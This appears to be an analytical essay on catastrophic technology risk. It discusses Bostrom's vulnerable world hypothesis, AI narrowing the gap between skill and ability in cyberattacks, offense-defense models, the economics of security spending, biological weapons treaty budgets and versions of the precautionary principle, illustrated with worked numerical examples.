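- Type 0 ("surprising strangelets"): a technology carries a hidden risk, and people who would have agreed to go ahead cause devastation by accident. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that converts the Earth into strange matter. Physicists consider the chance negligible, but experts do miscalculate. In 1954 American scientists expected about 6 megatons from the Castle Bravo bomb test and got 15.

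Only Type 1 matches Schneier's worry about what a single person can do. Licensing individuals would do nothing to prevent a safe first strike, because the governments that issue the licences have the weapons. The misaligned incentives in Schneier's first premise are enough to cause worse global warming, without any malice or hacking.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His general remedies, intensive surveillance and strong global governance, have their own dangers.

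### Many people, small chances

Simple arithmetic shows why Type 1 is so hard to defend against. Suppose N people could each cause a catastrophe, and each does so in a given year with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that any one person does not is 1 − p, so the chance that nobody does is (1 − p)^N. The yearly risk of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If ten million people each have a one in a hundred million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the total risk is about 9.5% a year. At that rate, the chance of getting through a century without one is about 1 in 22,000. Prevention that stops 99% of attempts still leaves a risk of about 9.5% a century.

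| People able to do it | Yearly chance for each | Attempts stopped | Risk per year | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 in 100 million | none | 9.5% | 99.995% |
| 10 million | 1 in 100 million | 99% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 1 in 100 million | 99.9% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 99% | 1% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | none | 0.01% | 1% |

When p is small, the risk depends almost entirely on N × p, the expected number of catastrophes per year. Limiting the capability to 10,000 people therefore reduces the risk as much as letting ten million people have it and stopping 99.9% of their attempts.

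The weakest input is p, the chance that someone wants to destroy a city, tries and succeeds. Nobody has measured it. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an undeterrable residual, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide, but wanting to destroy a city is much easier than doing it. If p were one in ten billion, the unprotected world would already be as safe as the table's second row.

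Putting a single best guess for p into the formula exaggerates the long-run danger because it ignores uncertainty about p. Suppose there is a 90% chance that nobody will ever manage such an attack and a 10% chance that p is one in ten million. The average is still one in a hundred million, but the risk over a century is about 10%, not 99.995%. Each year without a catastrophe is also some evidence that p is low.

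The calculation also assumes that one success is enough to devastate civilisation. With easily made nuclear weapons, it would take the destruction of hundreds of cities. The table's first row implies about ten successes a century, so hundreds would be very unlikely. A pathogen that spreads by itself is more worrying. Bostrom makes the same comparison, arguing that most cities would probably survive if a team of five could build one small nuclear device in a year, but that civilisation would probably last only a few years if the same effort could produce a disease that kills billions.

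Finally, applying the 99% figure to every attempt assumes that the attempts are independent. But attackers, like the saboteur with the two valves, can learn which 1% of attempts get through and copy them.

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%. The effect is much smaller than in the table's first row, where halving p nearly halves the yearly risk, because nobody knows how destructive a future technology would be, and so how many attackers it would take to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom treats each tenfold step in destructiveness, from a million deaths per attacker up to everyone alive, as roughly equally likely. There are almost four steps, and halving the number of attackers offsets less than a third of one, so it changes the outcome in only about 8% of cases. Prevention helps much more once it is good enough to bring the expected number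 of catastrophes below one.

### AI and the skill needed for harm

Most dangerous acts require skill, which keeps N small. In July 2026 Schneier argued in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* that computers had separated what people can do from what they know how to do, and that AI is widening the gap. In 1998, seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a Senate committee that they could take down the internet in thirty minutes, and they had the skill to make that at least partly credible. "Script kiddies", who run attack tools that others have written, need very little skill. Schneier says that most current AI systems can carry out cyberattacks automatically. He was responding to a warning about this from the security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries.

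AI might raise p as well as N. Schneier thinks murderous doctors are rare because long training also instils an ethical code, and it presumably screens out some impulsive people too. Newcomers with the ability but not the training might therefore be more dangerous on average than professionals. However, a commenter on his blog pointed out that a defence that stops one script kiddie stops them all. That holds if they all copy a known attack, but less so if each has a model that can look for new ones.

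Schneier also writes that smaller open models are "just as good as" the leading companies' models. This seems overstated. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put open-weight models, which anyone can download, a few months behind the most capable closed ones. Schneier's practical conclusion still holds, since restrictions at the leading companies would delay the spread of these capabilities by only months.

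Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities in Firefox, which shows what a model can do for professionals but not how much it helps a novice. Schneier's essay and the Five Eyes warning are expert judgements. A trial that gives novices the same task with and without a model would be stronger evidence than either.

In biology, Kapoor and Narayanan are more sceptical than Schneier. They accept that AI may lower some information barriers, but an attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and tacit know-how learned by doing. Critics are less reassured. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the pair's earlier work, names biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk.

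Both sides could be right. Suppose an attacker must get past five obstacles and has a one in ten chance at each. The attack would succeed once in 100,000 tries. If AI removed one obstacle, it would succeed once in 10,000. Any one attacker would still almost certainly fail, but the expected number of catastrophes would be ten times higher.

Limiting access to AI is also harder than limiting access to nuclear weapons, which began inside governments. The Federation of American Scientists points out in its *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026) that AI involves many more actors, particularly private companies.

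### Whether defence catches up

Defenders use technology too, and more of it on both sides need not favour the attacker. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examined what happens when attacker and defender both invest more. One of their models covers software with a fixed number of unknown vulnerabilities, V. If the attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds and fixes D, also at random, the attacker can expect A × (V − D) / V of the vulnerabilities it found to still work.

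With ten vulnerabilities and one unit of effort on each side, the attacker finds an average of 0.9 that the defender has missed. The number rises to 2.5 with five units each, then falls to 0.9 with nine and zero with ten. At first the two sides mostly find different vulnerabilities, but eventually the defender finds nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a defensive line has gaps until it is dense enough.

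The pattern holds if a full defence stops attacks at every point where it is in place, and if the defender can eventually cover every point. Missile defence probably does not meet the second condition, because interceptors packed densely enough would interfere with one another. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its missile, ten missiles against ten interceptors would lead to one expected hit, and a hundred against a hundred would lead to ten. The pair left attacks with pathogens and various forms of terrorism for future work.

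Their model is encouraging about software, but it leaves out new vulnerabilities, which programmers add all the time. It also measures only the average number of successful attacks. Even after a defender has closed nine out of ten vulnerabilities, an attacker still has, on average, nearly one that works. That is tolerable for bank fraud, but not when a single successful attack would be a catastrophe.

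A technology can also pass through a dangerous middle period, when attackers have gained more from it than defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of the early internet, when fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Engineers repaired the damage, and security improved. An engineered pandemic at the equivalent stage might leave no second chance to improve defenses. This is a good reason for what Bostrom calls differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them, so that the protection comes first.

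### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor had already proposed resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, as the main approach to catastrophic risks in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In the 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that keeping a technology out of the wrong hands is brittle because it depends on one chokepoint. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. If restrictions provide only a few months' delay, they would use that time to build defences for hospitals, schools and power grids. They point out that automated tools have been "superhuman" at finding software vulnerabilities for years, and that defenders made good use of them even though anyone could use them for free.

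Schneier agreed in 2013 that resilience was the best answer available. He noted that the United States had survived Hurricane Katrina's destruction of New Orleans, but he found it hard to see how resilience could do more than gain time. The rest of the country could also help New Orleans, whereas a global pandemic could leave no unharmed region to send help.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking who has access to dangerous materials. Both measures restrict people before any harm occurs. They mainly want those restrictions at laboratory suppliers instead of AI companies. Prevention and recovery are also more effective together than either is alone. If screening stops nine in ten attempts and a good public health response contains nine in ten of the rest, together they stop or contain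 99%, provided that the same flaw doesn't defeat both.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have done little to build resilience so far. It requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a company. That is a weakness of the institutions Schneier wants to redesign, so Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience partly supports his case for redesign.

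### Whether the danger is real

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen gave the name "friendly world hypothesis" to the view that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even under present governance. Nielsen implicitly believed this for most of his life but has come to doubt it.

The best evidence for a friendly world is the record of science, which has done far more good than harm. Another argument is that if disaster were easy to trigger, natural processes would have triggered it at some point in billions of years. Nielsen replies that these processes are random and have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while a person who understands the subject can search for a dangerous one deliberately. He also calculates that the energy in a nuclear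 explosion would cost only about $50,000 per kiloton at wholesale electricity prices. The difficulty of making the nuclear material has protected people, but nobody could have counted on that fact of physics beforehand.

This answers the argument from nature, but it doesn't show that easy routes to catastrophe exist. Nielsen accepts that nobody can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way.

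The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the numbers. His blog post *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's view of biological risk. Ord argued that as biotechnology spreads, the pool of people who might include someone with "omnicidal tendencies" grows thousands or millions of times larger. This is the many-actors argument again. It shows that the risk is growing but not how large it is, because a sufficiently tiny risk is still small when multiplied by a million.

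Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, also criticises people who confuse the risk in one period with the cumulative risk over the whole future. A civilisation that faces the table's 9.5% risk every century can expect to survive about 9.5 more centuries. If it eliminated the risk for this century only, it could expect 10.5. That gain of one century would be the same if the risk were 1% or 20%, because later dangers remain. *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (Vanderbilt University, 2023) reports Thorstad's advice that people who want to prioritise these risks should stop arguing that they are already high.

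The advice is sound for one-off protection, but Schneier is proposing institutions, which are supposed to last. One that cut the risk from 9.5% to 1% in every century would raise the expected future from 9.5 centuries to 99. But Ada Palmer's warning that political systems wear down applies here too, because legislators would have to keep paying for the protection through decades without a catastrophe to get that gain. People alive now have good reason to avoid a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe however long the future may be.

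## Scarce resources and the cost of security

Protection against rare disasters works only if somebody keeps paying for it. Schneier ended the keynote by warning of "a vastly constrained resource environment". This could mean that natural resources are so scarce that further growth costs more than it yields, or that institutions have too little money, staff and attention to guard everything that needs guarding. Schneier's remarks on growth are about natural resources, but the case for building security into new institutions depends mostly on the limits of what institutions have.

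### Natural limits

In 2009, scientists led by Johan Rockström proposed nine planetary boundaries, including limits for climate, fresh water and the loss of species. They argued that crossing a boundary raises the risk of large and perhaps irreversible damage. A team led by Katherine Richardson judged in 2023 that humanity had crossed six of the nine, and in 2025 the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research added ocean acidification as a seventh. Critics object that several boundaries, such as land use, add up local conditions and have no known global tipping point.

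The main evidence on the other side is decoupling, in which an economy grows faster than its use of resources (relative decoupling) or grows while that use falls (absolute decoupling). Britain has roughly halved its domestic greenhouse gas emissions since 1990 while its economy has grown by about 80%, though the fall is smaller if emissions from making its imports are included. Globally, material use has decoupled only in the relative sense. The UN Environment Programme estimates that the world extracted about 30 billion tonnes of materials in 1970 and over 100 billion in 2024, while the economy grew even faster. Helmut Haberl and colleagues reviewed 835 studies in 2020 and found that relative decoupling was common and lasting absolute decoupling was rare.

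Schneier's claim that growing the pie "can end up costing more than the increase in pie size" is true of some growth, such as growth that depends on burning coal, but the evidence does not show that it is true of growth in general. The argument for security doesn't depend on the general claim, because even a society with unlimited clean energy would have to stop people from releasing engineered pathogens, though it could afford the protection more easily.

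### What competition buys

Schneier also argues that societies waste much of what they have on conflict. His examples are the $14.5 billion spent on the 2020 elections, the cost of advertising, and the billions lost on failed ventures. He says people put up with these costs because they thought central planning was worse, but that conflict has since become more expensive and coordination cheaper. As evidence, he ranks Apple's stock market value against countries' GDP, which would make Apple the eighth largest country. This comparison is misleading because market value is the price of a whole company, while GDP is what a country produces in one year.

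Some of the spending cancels out. If both parties halved their campaign budgets, the same candidates would probably win most of the races. That is a good argument for spending caps, which Britain has, but a weak one against elections. The $14.5 billion spent on campaigns was about 0.2% of federal spending in 2020, so the contest paid for itself if it made federal spending even slightly better.

Competition produces information that a planner would otherwise have to gather. The economist Lee Benham found in 1972 that Americans paid about a quarter more for glasses in states that restricted advertising for them, presumably because buyers couldn't easily compare prices. Investors learn what customers don't want from other people's failed ventures. Competition also restrains the powerful, since an opposition party has a strong incentive to look for abuses that the governing party would like to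 hide. An institution that suppressed rivalry to save money would have to pay inspectors to do some of this work, and they might be less motivated than rivals.

Schneier accepts part of this reply. By the end of the keynote, he wants to "harness conflict" and move from a game in which players fight each other to one in which they struggle together against their environment.

Cooperation on a large scale has its own costs. Schneier distinguishes four things that let people trust each other: morals, reputation, laws and security technology. Morals and reputation cost little but work best among people who know each other. Laws and security technology work among strangers, but they are expensive and easier to hack. Uber, for example, uses constant surveillance to assure drivers and passengers that neither will attack the other. A large society therefore has to spend money on much of the trust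 that a village gets for free, and it must decide how much to spend.

### How much protection is worth buying

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) calculates how much a firm should spend to protect a set of data. Let L be the potential loss, already multiplied by the chance that someone attacks, and v the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more. The expected loss is then vL. Spending z dollars lowers the chance of success from v to S(z, v), so the firm's total expected cost is S(z, v) × L + z. Because each extra dollar buys less protection than the one before, the firm should stop when one more dollar would reduce the expected loss by only a dollar.

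Suppose that a firm expects to lose $400,000 if it spends nothing on security, and that spending z dollars divides the chance of a breach by 1 + z/100,000. Spending $100,000 then halves the chance, and spending a total of $300,000 cuts it to a quarter of its original level.

| Spending | Remaining expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| $50,000 | $267,000 | $317,000 |
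| $100,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| $200,000 | $133,000 | $333,000 |
| $300,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |

The best amount to spend is $100,000, a quarter of the expected loss. A firm that spent $300,000 would suffer fewer breaches but would be no better off than if it had spent nothing. If the data were half as vulnerable before any spending, the expected loss would be $200,000 and the best amount to spend would be about $41,400, or 21% of that loss.

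Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of functions relating security spending to the probability of a breach, optimal spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. Mathematicians later extended the result to many other functions, according to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016). The Robert H. Smith School of Business's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026) reports that Gordon and Loeb still recommend 37% as a general ceiling.

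The 37% ceiling does not hold in every case. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed cases that meet all of the original assumptions and justify spending close to 50% of the expected loss. If one technical assumption is relaxed, the share can approach 100%. Enough spending can eliminate some threats completely, and if each dollar up to that point reduces risk by nearly the same amount, it makes sense to keep spending until the threat is gone. Large fixed costs can also push the share above 37%, since a containment laboratory, for example, offers no protection until it is complete.

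Gordon and Loeb say their model doesn't suit catastrophic losses. It assumes that the firm is neutral about risk, so that a certain loss of $1 million is as bad as a one in a thousand chance of losing $1 billion. They consider this unrealistic when the loss is immense, and say that people who dislike risk should spend more. But a private firm can't lose more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs ten times its value or a thousand times.

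Most of a catastrophe's cost falls on outsiders. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an extension of the model that adds their losses to the firm's own. If a breach costs a laboratory $1 million and everyone else $9 million, and is certain to happen without more protection, the ceiling on worthwhile security spending rises from $370,000 to $3.7 million. The laboratory will not spend the larger sum unless someone requires it to.

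The same arithmetic gives large figures for society as a whole. If a disaster that would cost $10 trillion has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $10 billion a year, and 37% of that is $3.7 billion. The $10 trillion is somewhat less than the International Monetary Fund's estimate of the output lost to Covid-19. This means only that large budgets could be worthwhile. If nobody knows how to reduce the risk, the right amount to spend on guards is zero, and some of the money should go to research.

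Gordon and Loeb also found that the most vulnerable assets are not always the best ones to protect. In one of their examples, with a potential loss of $400,000, extra spending pays only if the chance of a successful attack is between roughly 10% and 70%. Below that range the data are safe enough, and above it protection costs too much. This helps an agency with a small budget, but it assumes that the chance of attack is fixed, when an intelligent attacker who notices that the agency has stopped protecting one entrance will use it.

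### Whose effort counts

When many parties share the same danger, the value of one party's spending depends on what the others do. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that a group's protection may equal the sum of its members' efforts, the smallest effort (weakest link) or the largest (best shot). Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses the example of a city's defences. If safety depends on the strength of one wall, everyone's work adds up. If attackers can climb over the lowest stretch, safety depends on the builder who does the least. If the city has several walls, only the highest one matters.

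Protection against disease depends partly on everyone's combined effort, partly on the weakest effort and partly on the best one. Countries that monitor outbreaks each add to a common stock of information. A dangerous pathogen can escape from whichever laboratory has the poorest controls. A single good vaccine can protect everyone, whoever develops it.

A small example shows how the incentives differ. Suppose a catastrophe would cost country A $16 million and country B $9 million, and each country considers only its own losses. If effective spending is x million dollars, the chance of avoiding the catastrophe is x/(x + 1).

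| Safety depends on | Spending when each decides alone | Chance of safety | Best joint spending | Chance of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | A $3m, B nothing | 75% | $4m in total | 80% |
| Weakest link | $2m each | 67% | about $2.5m each | 72% |
| Best shot | A $3m, B nothing, or B $2m, A nothing | 75% or 67% | $4m by one country | 80% |

With total effort, A pays for everything because it has more to lose, and B free-rides. With the weakest link, B stops spending at $2 million, and anything A spends beyond that is wasted. Varian treats best shot as equivalent to total effort, with the party that gains most making the effort. But if B has already spent $2 million, A does better to rely on B than to spend $3 million itself. That fits Hirshleifer's finding that groups undersupply protection most severely under best shot and less severely under the weakest link. Harrison and Hirshleifer,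 in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, reported the same ordering when people played such games in sequence.

Besides free riding, there is another danger when security depends on the weakest link. If B spends nothing, A gains nothing by spending, so both can get stuck with no protection. Varian shows that they avoid this trap if one party visibly moves first. He also shows that total-effort systems become more reliable as a group grows, while weakest-link systems become less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom care is very expensive. This is a serious problem when security depends on the weakest of nearly two hundred countries.

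The cheapest remedy may be to pay for other people's security. If A gives B $100,000 on condition that both raise their spending from $2 million to $2.5 million, both come out ahead. A rich country with excellent laboratories may gain more safety by improving someone else's than by improving its own. Liability can also help. Varian finds that in weakest-link cases a court should set a standard of care and hold only those who fall below it liable. But after a catastrophe there may be no court, or no defendant with enough money to cover the damage.

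Varian also adds an attacker, whose effort subtracts from the defender's. If defense costs less relative to the defender's potential loss than attack costs relative to the attacker's potential gain, the attacker gives up and the defender spends just enough to deter it. Otherwise the defender has to spend all it can. A fanatic who values destruction very highly forces the defender to do this, so making materials harder to get may cost less than guarding every possible target.

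### What protective bodies have to spend

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has 189 member states but no international organisation to implement it, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling...* (2025). The unit organises meetings and collects the members' yearly declarations. In 2022 the members decided to increase the unit's staff from three to four. The introductory guide *Biological Weapons Convention*, whose membership figures date from September 2024, puts the treaty's annual budget at just over $2.1 million.

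| Body | Approximate yearly budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| BWC and its support unit | $2.1 million (2024) | 4 agreed posts |
| IAEA safeguards, which check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons | €150 million (early 2020s) | several hundred |
| UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models | £66 million (2025) | over 100 technical staff |

The bodies do different jobs, so the figures don't show which are underfunded. IAEA inspectors travel to more than a thousand sites, while the BWC unit has no inspection role. Still, one country spends roughly forty times as much on its AI institute as all countries together spend on the common budget of the biological weapons treaty. Voluntary contributions help a little. The BWC Implementation Support Unit notes, for instance, that the European Union paid for a regional workshop in Qatar in 2024.

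The treaty's budget is small even though its members could afford more. Each member state contributes about $11,000 a year on average, and American election spending in 2020 would have covered the whole budget for almost seven thousand years. Richard Guthrie, who reports on the negotiations, wrote in *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2025) that the first steps to strengthen the treaty would cost two to three times the current budget. Even if this were added to the current budget, each member would pay less than $50,000 on average. But many governments apply a "zero-growth" rule to the budgets of international bodies, whatever the sums involved.

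BWC members decide by consensus, and their attention and consent are scarcer than money. CBW Events (2025) reported that Russia's objections about how observers may take part have kept the annual meetings from adopting rules of procedure, so members have not properly discussed the budget since 2022. The December 2025 meeting was due to last three days but ended on the first, without agreement on a programme of work or the rules, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). Five officers and an intern from the support unit were there to assist, and a larger budget would not have helped them much.

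### Paying early or late

Building security in early usually costs less than repairing an institution later, but the money is spent even if the protection turns out to be unnecessary. Suppose it would cost $10 million to secure a new institution now and $30 million to do it in ten years, and there is a 30% chance that the institution will turn out to need it. The expected cost of waiting is $9 million, so waiting is slightly cheaper. Suppose there is also a one in a thousand chance of a $10 billion disaster during those ten years that early protection would have prevented. The expected cost of waiting is then $19 million, and early protection is clearly better. In this example, the case for early protection depends much more on the possible disaster than on the price of repairs.

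The evidence that faults cost much more to fix later is weaker than its reputation suggests. Software engineers often say that fixing a fault after release costs a hundred times as much as fixing it during design. The figure goes back to work by Barry Boehm, who found ratios that high in large projects but closer to five in small ones. When Tim Menzies and colleagues examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, they found no consistent evidence that faults took more effort to fix when engineers dealt with them later. These were ordinary software faults, many of them small. An institution that lacks the power to inspect has a more fundamental flaw, and nobody seems to have measured the ratio of late to early repair costs for institutions.

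The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is at least a suggestive case. Its drafters left out formal arrangements to verify compliance. In the 1990s, members began negotiating a binding protocol to strengthen the treaty, but the talks collapsed in 2001. A new working group began in 2023 with 15 meeting days a year. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the group had settled about nine-tenths of its draft report by August 2026. The role of consensus was still in dispute, and delegates had spent time on whether "biannually" in an older text meant twice a year or every two years. The last scheduled session begins on 7 December 2026. The group's chair has warned that some measures might otherwise have to wait until 2032, sixty years after the treaty opened for signature.

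The delay does not prove that verification would have been easy to include in 1972. Governments might have refused to sign, and a weak treaty may well have been better than none. CBW Events credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading widely. Safeguards added later can also succeed. The IAEA gained wider inspection powers in 1997, after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme. More than 140 states have since accepted these powers, but acceptance was voluntary and some states refused.

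When money is short, it makes sense to settle early the terms that would need every member's consent to change, and to leave ordinary purchases for later. A new treaty could include a right of inspection and a formula for raising its members' contributions, while the members hire only a few inspectors until the danger grows. Equipment bought too soon may guard against the wrong threat, but an unused right costs almost nothing to keep. Granting that right is a political concession, though, and states must make it at the start, when any of them can still refuse to join.

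## Precaution and prior permission

A right of inspection lets an authority see what people are doing, but for some technologies governments go further and forbid an activity until an authority has allowed it. In the 2023 keynote, Schneier compared three sets of rules, each stricter than the last. The rules for cars cover driving licences, traffic, vehicle standards and road design. Pilot licences are much harder to get, and an agency regulates the design and testing of aircraft and oversees the industry day to day. The rules for medicines cover everything from research to dispensing.

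Schneier called this approach the precautionary principle and defined it as prohibiting new things that could be deadly unless they are specifically allowed. That definition describes prior permission, which is only one way of being cautious.

| Approach | Before the activity | If harm follows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The operator publishes or reports information | Other laws decide who pays | Reports of toxic emissions |
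| Liability | The operator needs nobody's consent | Whoever caused the harm pays | Most defective products |
| Precautionary limit | Everyone obeys a limit, though nobody has yet proved harm | The state punishes those who broke the limit | A ban on a suspect pesticide |
| Prior permission | The operator must convince an authority | The authority can withdraw its approval | New medicines |

Most industries face a mixture of these. American car makers certify their own models, for instance, while drivers need a licence and aircraft makers need a certificate for each design.

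Schneier went on to call precaution of this kind "no longer sufficient", since a single violation could now harm people all over the world. He didn't elaborate, but this is probably because permission rules restrain only the people who ask for permission. An unlicensed pilot might kill a few hundred people, while someone who releases a pathogen might kill millions. When many people have that ability, even stopping 99% of attempts may not be enough. On this reading, societies still need permission rules, but they also need ways to prevent evasion and to survive it.

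### Weak and strong versions

The argument for precaution starts from bad experiences with waiting for proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, whose danger regulators disregarded while the link to lung disease was unproven. By the time scientists had established the link, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. The article also compares two well-known wordings of the precautionary principle.

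The weaker version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992. Under the declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage may not postpone cost-effective measures because they lack full scientific certainty. They can still decline to act because a measure costs too much.

About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote the stronger version at the Wingspread Conference in 1998. They held that when an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautions even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and that whoever proposes the activity should bear the burden of proof. Their wording does not require the harm to be serious or the precautions to be cost-effective. The burden of proof matters because at first nobody can prove that a new technology is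 safe or dangerous, so whichever side has to prove its case will lose.

### The argument from ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) defend a strong version of the principle for the small class of cases where harm could spread through a whole system and be irreversible. In those cases, they would forbid an action suspected of causing severe public harm unless scientists are nearly certain it is safe. They call such an outcome ruin, after the gambler who loses everything and cannot keep playing.

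Small risks of ruin add up over repeated ventures, just as they do across many people who could each cause a catastrophe. If each venture carries a one in ten thousand risk of ruin, the total chance of ruin is about 10% after a thousand ventures, 63% after ten thousand and 99% after fifty thousand. Each venture looks reasonable on its own, and anyone who accepts one has the same reason to accept the next.

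Averages can hide this. Suppose a thousand gamblers repeatedly stake all they own on a bet that has a 99% chance of a 5% gain and a 1% chance of total loss. Each bet raises a gambler's expected wealth by almost 4%. After 100 bets, the group's average wealth should be about 48 times what it was, but about 630 gamblers will have nothing. After 500 bets, only about seven will still be playing. A few very rich survivors keep the average high, but humanity is in the position of a single gambler, so the group's average is a poor guide to its prospects.

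Taleb and colleagues' second argument is based on how long harm lasts. If harm is the amount of destruction multiplied by its duration, then permanent destruction is infinitely bad. Any chance of it, however small, carries an infinite expected harm that no finite benefit can outweigh. It also follows that people who distrust scientific models should be more cautious, because unreliable models make it harder to rule out disaster.

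The first argument is sound if the risk stays constant, but risks can shrink. If the first venture has a 1% chance of ruin and each later one has half the risk of the one before, the total risk across all ventures never exceeds 2%. Institutions that learn from near misses might reduce risk in a similar way. The argument also gives no reason to refuse a single small risk that nobody will repeat.

If ruin is infinitely bad, even a tiny chance of it makes a choice infinitely bad. This applies to rejecting a technology as well as allowing it, because the rejected technology might have prevented some other catastrophe. If the future is enormously valuable but finite, probabilities matter again. Taleb and colleagues partly avoid the problem by treating some risks as practically zero, since the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations. They also ask whether harm could spread, which is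 often easier to judge than how likely the harm is.

They used this test to distinguish nuclear power from genetically modified crops. A reactor accident does mostly local damage of a well-studied kind, so the team thought ordinary cost-benefit analysis was adequate for small-scale nuclear power. Modified crops can breed with wild plants, and farmers grow them over vast areas, so the team wanted severe limits on them.

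The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) wrote in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that genetically modified crops and nuclear power now look "badly out of date" as examples of where worst-case reasoning should apply. The US National Academies reviewed the research in 2016 and found no substantiated evidence that food from modified crops was less safe than other food. Taleb and colleagues could reply that a lack of observed harm doesn't rule out hidden risks, but then it is hard to see what evidence would ever clear a technology of suspicion. An engineered pathogen fits their test much better, because it copies itself and crosses borders.

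### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, called the strong principle "literally paralyzing" because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. A regulator forbidden to create risks could not choose any of them. A ban on genetically modified crops, for example, could deprive very poor people of cheap food. People who think the principle offers clear guidance are usually overlooking the risks of going without the new technology.

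Sunstein still supported some precaution, and *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposed two narrower principles. When harm would be irreversible and regulators know little about it, they should pay now to keep the option of preventing it later. When a catastrophe is possible, they should take special precautions against the worst case.

One way to decide how far to take those precautions is the maximin rule, under which a regulator chooses the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, argued that this is reasonable when nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the decision-makers care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, the other options have unacceptable outcomes, and the threat is realistic.

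Sunstein replied in 2024 that people nearly always care about the gains. Where they don't, the rule is trivial, since anyone would give up something they don't want to avoid a disaster. He also thinks complete ignorance of the probabilities is rare, because regulators can often at least put a risk within a range, such as 1% to 5%. He suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much a society would lose by avoiding it. Regulators can often answer both questions without knowing the probabilities.

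### One choice, three methods

Suppose a laboratory wants to release a vaccine that spreads by itself among wild bats, to stop a disease before it reaches people. The regulator can allow a full release, allow a trial on a remote island, or ban the vaccine. These invented figures give the benefit or loss compared with a ban:

| Option | If the vaccine works | If it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | $20 billion gain | $10 trillion loss |
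| Island trial | $12 billion gain | $100 billion loss |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |

To find the expected value of each option, the regulator multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. If the vaccine has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, the full release is worth about $19 billion and the trial about $12 billion, so the regulator should allow the release. If the chance is 1 in 100, the release has an expected loss of $80 billion, while the trial is still worth about $11 billion. The release is better than the trial only if the risk is below roughly 1 in 1,200, and a regulator may have no idea whether it is. The trial is better than the ban as long as the risk is below about 11%.

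Under maximin, the regulator would ban the vaccine, because a ban has the least bad worst case in the table. But the table leaves out the disease. If the disease could cost $200 billion unchecked, and even a failed trial would teach scientists how to stop it, the ban would have a worse worst case than the trial, and maximin would favour the trial. This illustrates Sunstein's objection that the result depends on which dangers the regulator thought to include.

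Under the narrower principle, the regulator compares the stakes. A full release gains at most $8 billion over a trial and risks a loss a hundred times larger, so the regulator should refuse it. The trial also keeps open the option of stopping. Banning the trial too would avoid a possible loss of $100 billion, but a large economy can recover from that, so the regulator should use ordinary estimates of the odds to decide whether to allow it. A small country might reasonably decide differently.

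*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* offers two reasons to give the worst case extra weight: the probabilities are vague, and worse outcomes deserve more attention even when the probabilities are known. A regulator who relies only on the first reason should become less cautious if good research shows that the risk is 1 in 10,000.

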